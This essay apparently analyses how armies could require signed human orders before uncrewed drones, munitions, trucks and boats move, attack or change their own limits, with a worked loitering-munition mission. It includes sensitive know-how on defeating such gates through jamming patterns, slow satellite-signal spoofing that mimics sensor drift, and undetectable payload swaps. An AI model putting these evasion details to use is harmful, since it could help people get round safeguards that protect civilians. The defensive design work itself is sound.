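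But a person in the vehicle's path is in danger whatever the vehicle is called. A rule based on effects would cover any vehicle that can do enough harm, and it is hard to decide how much is enough. The FAA's Category 3 injury limit is 34 joules, and a one-tonne forklift has that much kinetic energy at slightly under 1 km/h. A threshold that low would cover nearly every vehicle an army owns. A threshold of 100,000 joules would still cover a 20-tonne truck moving faster than about 11 km/h, but it would miss a 3 kg loitering munition that dives with 2,400 joules and can kill a person.

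Lawmakers could instead base the rule on the order, so that a vehicle counts as a weapon once someone sends it to hit something. The table compares the three approaches, using 34 joules as the effects threshold.

| Vehicle | Tied to weapons | Tied to effects | Tied to the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition in storage | applies | applies, because of what it can do in flight | does not apply yet |
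| Ramming interceptor in storage | applies if purpose counts | applies | does not apply yet |
| Cargo truck delivering supplies | does not apply | applies | does not apply |
| Cargo truck on its way to ram a checkpoint | probably does not apply | applies | applies |

The last column classifies the two trucks correctly, but too late to be useful. The truck must have a gate on board before someone orders it to ram, and the manufacturer will have fitted one only if a rule applied when the army bought the truck.

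An army could keep "weapon" as the test for senior approval and put the requirement for a movement gate in its system safety rules, which already cover unarmed vehicles and get stricter as the risk rises. A slow truck in a fenced depot might then need only a lock on starting, while the same truck on public roads would need more. For this to work, the safety rules would have to treat a deliberate but unauthorized journey as a hazard, even when every part of the vehicle works as designed.

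## Which functions need a signed order, by type of vehicle

Whoever writes that requirement will have to list the functions it locks. No army or standards body seems to have published such a list, so the one below is inferred from the physics, accidents and attacks already described. Another analyst could reasonably change several entries. Official guidance supports a few of the entries. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends that a weapon fire only after at least two independent, validated messages arrive in the right order. It also recommends that propulsion stay off when a vehicle powers up, and suggests an expiry time for any command that affects safety.

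### When a lock is worth having

A gate does harm whenever it refuses an order it should have obeyed. Let q be the share of attempts to use a function that nobody authorized, H the harm if such an attempt succeeds, and C the cost of refusing an authorized one. If the gate stops a share s of the unauthorized attempts and wrongly refuses a share r of the others, it is worth having when

q × s × H > (1 − q) × r × C.

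Suppose one attempt in 10,000 is unauthorized, and a lock that requires a signed order stops 99 percent of unauthorized attempts but wrongly refuses 1 percent of authorized ones. The lock is then worth having only if an unauthorized use does at least about 100 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A lock on starting a truck easily meets that threshold, because a truck that won't start in its depot only delays a delivery, while a stolen truck driven into a crowd kills people. A lock on landing doesn't meet it, because refusing a landing can crash the aircraft and an unauthorized landing seldom hurts anyone.

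Nobody has a good figure for q, and q would rise sharply if thieves or plotters took an interest in the vehicles. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking functions than for deciding close cases.

### Nine functions and five vehicles

In the table, "per use" means someone signs a new order each time, shortly before the vehicle acts. "Mission" means people sign one order before departure and the gate checks the order's limits throughout the trip. An ungated function needs no signature, either because a lock would do more harm than good or because the vehicle lacks the function. The interceptor here has no explosive, like the original Anvil, and the boat can carry weapons or a built-in charge.

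| Function | Bomb-dropping drone | Loitering munition | Ramming interceptor | Cargo ground vehicle | Uncrewed boat | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting the motors | mission | mission | mission | mission | mission | refusing a parked vehicle costs only time |
| Leaving a base or area | mission | mission | mission | mission | mission | a map and a clock can check this without a radio |
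| Exceeding a speed | mission | ungated | ungated | mission | mission | a wing needs speed to fly, and an interceptor needs it to catch its target |
| Descending or driving at people or objects | mission | per use | mission | per use | per use | for a vehicle that attacks by collision, this is the attack |
| Switching off collision avoidance | per use | per use | mission | per use | per use | few journeys need it off |
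| Powering or releasing a payload | per use | ungated (nothing to release) | ungated (no payload) | ungated | per use | a released weapon can't come back |
| Handing over a target | mission | mission | mission | mission | mission | the weapon that receives the target needs its own order |
| Detonating | per use | per use | ungated (no explosive) | ungated (no explosive) | per use | the explosion usually does the most harm |
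| Changing the software that sets these limits | per use | per use | per use | per use | per use | one change can open every other gate |

The top two rows are the same for every vehicle because any of them can carry an added payload, and the gate can't control the payload's own trigger. The drone boat that capsized its support boat in June 2025 is another argument for locking the motors. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson says that, according to preliminary findings, the boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command, but The Maritime Executive attributes it to a human participant.

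If the command came from an authorized console, a check on the sender alone would have let it through, so the gate also needs a mission order to compare the command with. Some designs require two actions to guard against slips. MTEC's *Safety system for operation of an unmanned aerial vehicle* describes a controller on which the operator must use two on-screen controls, one of them a slider, before the drone will launch. This would prevent an accidental launch but wouldn't stop someone who had stolen the controller.

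The fourth row needs a precise definition, since a truck in traffic is always driving toward something. The gate should act when the vehicle is on a collision course and about to pass the last controllable point. A truck's braking software already prevents it from passing that point until someone switches the software off, so one signature can cover both rows. The bomb-dropping drone has no reason to dive at anything, so its mission order can set a minimum height everywhere except its landing site.

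"Handing over a target" means sending a target's position to another weapon. A scout drone can get people killed this way without going near them. The mission order can list who may receive positions, but the stronger protection is that the weapon that attacks needs its own order. If the receiver is an artillery crew with no gate, the protection depends on the crew.

The bottom row matters most. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a paper on high-risk automated systems, separates the powers to give a command, approve it, veto it, and update the policy that decides which commands pass. Someone who can update the policy doesn't need to forge an attack order, because they can set the minimum height to zero, declare the whole city a permitted area, and let the gate approve what follows. An army should therefore require at least as many signatures to loosen a limit as to order an attack.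 Tightening a limit can take fewer signatures, but it still needs at least one, because otherwise an enemy could ground the force by shrinking every permitted area to nothing.

Under this scheme, a routine supply run needs one signed order before the truck leaves, while a bombing flight needs two, one to fly and one to drop the bombs.

### One mission, from launch to loss of link

The following order is for an invented loitering munition that cruises at 30 m/s, dives at 50 m/s and has a radio link. Three of five designated officers sign it before launch.

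| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | munition 31, one launch |
| Area | a corridor 18 km long and 2 km wide, then a search box 3 km square |
| Time to fly | 14:00 to 15:05 |
| Time to attack | 14:15 to 14:50 |
| Minimum height | 600 metres above the ground, except at launch, in a permitted dive and at the recovery site |
| Attack permission | one armoured vehicle in the box, if the named operator signs at the time |
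| If the link fails | no new attack; circle for up to five minutes, then fly to a disused quarry near the launch site |

The time and area limits follow Directive 3000.09, but the format draws more on India's "No Permission, No Takeoff" scheme. The Quality Council of India's manual *NPNT Test Tool* (2021) includes a sample permission file that lists the drone, the operator, the area, the times, a maximum height and the number of takeoffs. The maximum height helps keep civilian drones away from crewed aircraft, but an armed drone also needs a minimum height to keep it away from people below.

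**Launch.** Under the Indian manual, testers load a series of files into the drone, most with a single fault, such as a bad signature or the wrong drone, time or place. The drone must report the fault and keep its motors off. Munition 31 runs the same checks at 14:05, finds no fault and starts its motor. With the same file, a different munition would have failed the checks and stayed on its rail, as would Munition 31 a day later.

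**Transit.** The flight to the box takes ten minutes. At 30 m/s and 45° of bank, the munition's turn radius is about 92 metres. Adding 30 metres for the gate's one-second reaction time and 20 metres for position error gives about 140 metres, so the gate turns the munition back if it comes that close to the corridor's edge while heading out. A corridor 2 km wide leaves about 1.7 km to fly in freely.

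**Dive.** At 14:31 the operator sees an armoured vehicle in the box. The three officers have already approved the limits and named the operator whose signature counts. The operator signs one message to permit the dive and, with a separate control, another to arm the fuze. This matches the Pentagon guide's advice on two messages. The gate checks the time, the munition's position and the number of attacks so far, then lifts the height limit and suspends collision avoidance. The gate can't check whether the vehicle is armoured, so the operator must judge that.

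**Abort.** In a 60° dive the munition loses 43 metres of height a second and would reach the ground in about 14 seconds. Pulling out takes about 170 metres, including the height lost during the second the gate takes to react, so an abort works only in the first ten seconds. If the officers had set the minimum height at 300 metres, the operator would have had three seconds. The height field therefore limits the time available to call off an attack, as well as keeping the munition away from people.

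Suppose a bus pulls up beside the target six seconds into the dive. The operator aborts at 340 metres, and the munition levels off at about 170 metres. An abort needs only one signature, since waiting for a second would waste the few seconds available. Without any signature, the enemy could call off every attack. The Department of Defense guide recommends keeping the abort function separate from the AI software, so that a fault in that software can't block it. After the abort, the gate cancels both of the operator's messages and makes the fuze safe again, and the munition climbs back to 600 metres. A second attempt needs two new messages.

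**Loss of link.** If 20 seconds pass during the search without a valid message, the munition loses its permission to attack and starts to circle. Under the Pentagon guide, vehicles should distinguish an expected loss of contact from an unexpected one, so the order should also list any stretch of the route where hills block the radio.

The same timer is useless in a dive, which lasts 14 seconds. A one-second timer would work, but then a jammer next to the target could defeat every attack. If the munition keeps diving without a signal, nobody can abort the attack. The officers have to choose before launch, and the better choice depends on the place. The munition should break off near a village, but it could reasonably continue over empty ground if the target is clearly military.

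Permission to attack should always end before permission to fly. Here it ends at 14:50, leaving 15 minutes of permission to fly for a return trip that takes ten. If both had ended at 14:50, the gate would have had to bring down a live warhead wherever the munition happened to be.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes similar instructions, which it calls advance control directives, for weapons that will be out of contact for part of a mission. It also warns against too much detail, citing Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a rigid, phased plan nearly led the British attackers to disaster. Munition 31's order avoids this rigidity by setting boundaries and letting the munition and its operator choose the route within them.

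### Three positions on how much to lock

The simplest policy is to require a signed order only for the warhead. The Pentagon guide comes close to this. It requires two validated messages mainly for weapons. For movement, it requires only valid commands from the right controller, an abort function and a safe response to failures. A warhead-only policy works well for a drone that drops bombs, but it requires no signed orders for the cargo truck or the ramming interceptor.

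*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) is close to the opposite extreme. It proposes turning legal documents into rules that a machine can check, and its main military example is a fictional rescue drone in the mountains. An onboard chip checks every manoeuvre against an approved mission plan and blocks any that fall outside it, with or without a radio link. The drone's authority lapses at limits set in the plan. If commanders revoke it early, the chip stops the drone acting under the plan once the message arrives. Some kinds of attack could require approval from both a commander and a legal officer, given through separately run systems.

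This would cover a collision as well as an explosion, which is a real improvement on a warhead gate. But it is only a design, with no test flights, and Blycha and colleagues leave its application to lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper.

Requiring a signed order for all movement also takes staff time. Suppose a brigade flies 300 drones a day and three officers spend two minutes each on every order. That is 30 hours of reading a day. If one order can cover 20 drones with the same limits, the total falls to an hour and a half, but a careless order then affects 20 drones. Requiring a signature on everything may also make review less careful, because, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, a high volume of approvals can wear people down until they approve by reflex.

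The remaining position is to require approval for any action that could do more than a set amount of harm. In a June article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the researcher Oktenli (2026) argues that a machine's freedom to act should depend on the stakes. It could collect sensor data or reposition on its own, because these actions are low-stakes and reversible, but a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's approval. The check would be outside the AI system, where nobody could use persuasion to get past it, and the machine would abort if approval didn't arrive in time.

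The harm of a single step is hard to measure. The same article warns that "innocuous steps assemble into decisive harm", and that a control which checks each action separately can't detect where the sequence is going. A ramming attack, for example, consists entirely of repositioning.

One way round this, which goes beyond what Oktenli proposes, is to judge each step by the worst the vehicle could do before the gate can next stop it. Rocket range officers do something similar when they track where a rocket would land instead of where it is. A 20-tonne truck at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to brake, so it can travel 33 metres before it stops if the gate checks once a second, and nearly 160 if the gate checks every ten seconds. In a depot with nobody that close, the truck can drive freely. On a street with people on the pavement, it is always over the threshold, so it needs a mission order before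 it leaves the depot.

This third position is the best of the three, provided that it measures reachable harm and somebody senior sets the threshold. The table above shows roughly what it requires for the five vehicles. For a bomb-dropping drone at height, it is close to a warhead gate, while for a truck in a town it is close to gating all movement. This position is also the hardest to write down, because the same vehicle needs different locks in different places. A simple map of zones, each with its own list of locked functions, would be less precise but much easier to test.

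### When refusing is dangerous

The most serious objection to locking movement is that refusing a movement in flight can cause a crash. Some functions should therefore stay unlocked under any order, including climbing, turning away from a person and landing at a listed site. For every other function, the order must specify a substitute before takeoff, such as the quarry for munition 31.

India's scheme mostly avoids the problem by not refusing anything in the air. In the flight test QCI describes, the tester deliberately flies the drone across its boundary and brings it home. The drone passes if it logs the breach at least once a second, and a sample log shows 15 such entries in a row. Separate rules published in The Gazette of India required tamper-proof hardware for the permission check, and either a return-to-home function or a system to end the flight. Logging a breach is a sensible response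 when a survey drone strays over a field, but it is too late for a munition because the log can only help investigators afterward.

For boats, no single response is always safe. The Pentagon guide describes an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable. The boat's preset "safe state" made it circle until it ran out of fuel, and the guide suggests a remote shut-off instead. But a drifting boat is also a hazard, as the July 2025 collision showed. In a busy channel, a boat that can still steer should probably move slowly to a marked waiting area before cutting its engine.

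Some refusals will still lead to crashes. If the gate wrongly diverts 1 percent of flights and a tenth of the diversions crash, an army loses one extra aircraft in every thousand flights. Few people would notice that loss at the front, where units lose drones constantly, but it might be enough to rule out flights over a city in peacetime.

### Jamming, and whether "navigate" is harmless

If a vehicle needs permission to act, an enemy can try to jam the signal that carries it. CSIS points out that most current systems already have this weakness, since they depend on a continuous link to an operator and fall or drift off course without it. For them, a signed order loaded before takeoff adds little risk. The risk is greater for drones that armies have made autonomous so that jamming won't stop them.

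A second article by Oktenli (August 2026) offers the best answer so far. It proposes separate permissions for navigating, transmitting, nominating a target, tracking it, recommending an attack and carrying one out, instead of one switch for the whole weapon. Each permission has its own conditions, such as healthy sensors, a reliable position and a consistent view of the target. When a condition fails, the weapon immediately loses only the permissions that depend on it. A jammed munition might lose permission to attack but still be allowed to search, keep track of a target or return to a designated area.

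Regaining a permission should be slower than losing it. Oktenli describes a munition that briefly regains its link or a clear camera view. If one good reading restores full permission, the weapon can repeatedly gain and lose permission, and an enemy who controls the interference can influence when it attacks. The article therefore asks for lasting evidence, a second independent source, fresh approval from the operator, or a combination. It also ties each restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that a permission granted for one target track or software version doesn't carry over to the next.

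The slow recovery helps jammers in a way that the article doesn't work out. Suppose a munition needs 30 seconds of clean signals before it may attack again. A jammer that transmits for one second in every 30 can prevent an attack indefinitely while staying silent about 97 percent of the time, which makes it harder to find. The operator could approve the attack again if the link still works between pulses. Otherwise the army has to accept that a cheap jammer can protect a target from this munition, though not from one whose order permits an attack on other evidence.

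Permission to navigate is the weak point for a vehicle that can do harm by hitting things. Oktenli's degraded weapon may keep permission to navigate and reposition, which is fairly safe for a drone with bombs on a rack. But a loitering munition that has lost permission to attack can still fly into a building if its software may send it anywhere. If the dive counts as navigation, losing permission to attack only stops the munition from exploding.

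"Navigate" should therefore be at least two permissions. The first lets the vehicle keep its height, stay inside its area, and go home, while the second lets it descend or close in on something and should be grouped with the permission to attack. Munition 31 works this way. When its link fails, it keeps the first permission and loses the second. The proposal doesn't include this split, but it fits Oktenli's method of determining what evidence each class of action needs.

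Even a safer function, such as staying inside an assigned area, requires reliable evidence of the munition's position. If the satellite signal is false, a munition that appears to be inside its area may be flying over a town. When its position becomes doubtful, the munition should lose the freedom to roam its area, but it should still be free to climb and to follow a compass heading toward open ground chosen before launch.

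### Interceptors have seconds

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* argues that, in a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception can lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance. For example, if ten drones arrive together and an operator takes five seconds to decide on each, the last decision comes after 50 seconds. In that time, a drone flying at 185 km/h covers 2.6 km, and one flying at 600 km/h covers more than 8 km.

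Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require a minimum decision time, also five seconds, before an autonomous lethal attack. The proposal exempts time-critical defence, so the minimum wouldn't apply here.

This is why the table lists a mission order for the interceptor's collision. Officers could sign the order at the start of a shift, so no one would have to sign anything during the raid. The order could let 20 interceptors hit flying objects inside a block of air around the base for the next four hours, with one target each and never below 50 metres.

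The height limit protects people on the ground from an interceptor that somebody turns against them, but it also lets an attacking drone come in below it, at 30 metres for example. A base with open fields around it could set the limit lower on that side, or use guns or nets against drones below the limit. The order should also exclude any airspace that crewed aircraft use, because "flying object" describes a medical helicopter as well as a Shahed. A shift-long order relies on the boundaries and the recognition software, which are a weaker safeguard than a person who looks at each target. Such an order is acceptable mainly because the interceptor is small, carries no explosive and stays close to its base.

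### Wrong positions, and attacks inside the line

A gate that enforces an area depends on an accurate position reading. The Indian arming tests check whether a drone rejects a file for the wrong place, but they take the drone's position reading as correct. An attacker who can imitate satellite signals could make a munition over a town register a position still inside its permitted area.

Comparing the position signal with the munition's motion sensors can help reveal a false signal. Suppose the false signal shifts the apparent position by one metre a second, slowly enough that no single reading looks odd. After five minutes the error is 300 metres. Motion sensors that drift by 10 metres a minute would be off by only about 50 metres, so drift could not explain the gap between the two positions. The gate could then treat the position as lost and withdraw the permission to attack. A slower deception,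 at 10 metres a minute, could not be told apart from drift, but it would need an hour to move the munition 600 metres.

An area limit doesn't prevent an attack inside the permitted area. Munition 31's permitted area covers nine square kilometres, so if 500 people live in each, the limit doesn't protect 4,500 people. The minimum height and the operator's signature protect them, unless the operator is the attacker. Blycha and colleagues admit this general weakness in their own scheme, which doesn't constrain anything the written rules omit.

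Officers can reduce the exposure by drawing a smaller box. A box one kilometre square would contain 500 people, but the munition would be more likely to find nothing. Officers could also require a second person's signature for an attack near houses, though they would miss some targets. Whoever accepts the remaining risk should see the number of people in the box before signing, since a label such as "search box B" doesn't indicate how many there are.

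### What a weight check can find

The last objection concerns added payloads. A hovering drone's power rises with its weight to the power of 1.5, so power gives a slightly stronger signal than thrust:

power ratio = (new weight ÷ old weight)^1.5.

Adding half a kilogram to a 2 kg drone raises the power needed to hover by about 40 percent, which a gate could hardly fail to detect. Adding a hundred grams raises it by less than 8 percent, and a gust of wind or a worn propeller could easily have a similar effect. Replacing a 300-gram camera with 300 grams of explosive makes no difference that can be measured at the motors.

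The method will not work for the truck, because 20 kilograms of explosive adds only 0.1% to its 20-tonne weight, less than a tank of fuel does. Boats are no easier, because waves and fuel hide a small change in how low the hull sits.

Stating the expected weight in the order would help with small drones. The Indian permission file already has fields for the payload and its weight, but the manual marks both as unused. Seals can detect some changes that weighing can't. The Pentagon guide recommends that a vehicle detect tampering with parts such as the engine, the battery housing and the weapons, and be able to abort its mission if it finds any. A seal on a camera bay would reveal the swap that the motors can't detect, but not a package taped to the outside. A seal on a cargo truck's doors would have to be broken at every stop.

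For trucks and boats, guards who search the cargo will find more than any sensor on the vehicle. The lock that controls whether the vehicle can start and where it can go has to work even when the guards miss something.
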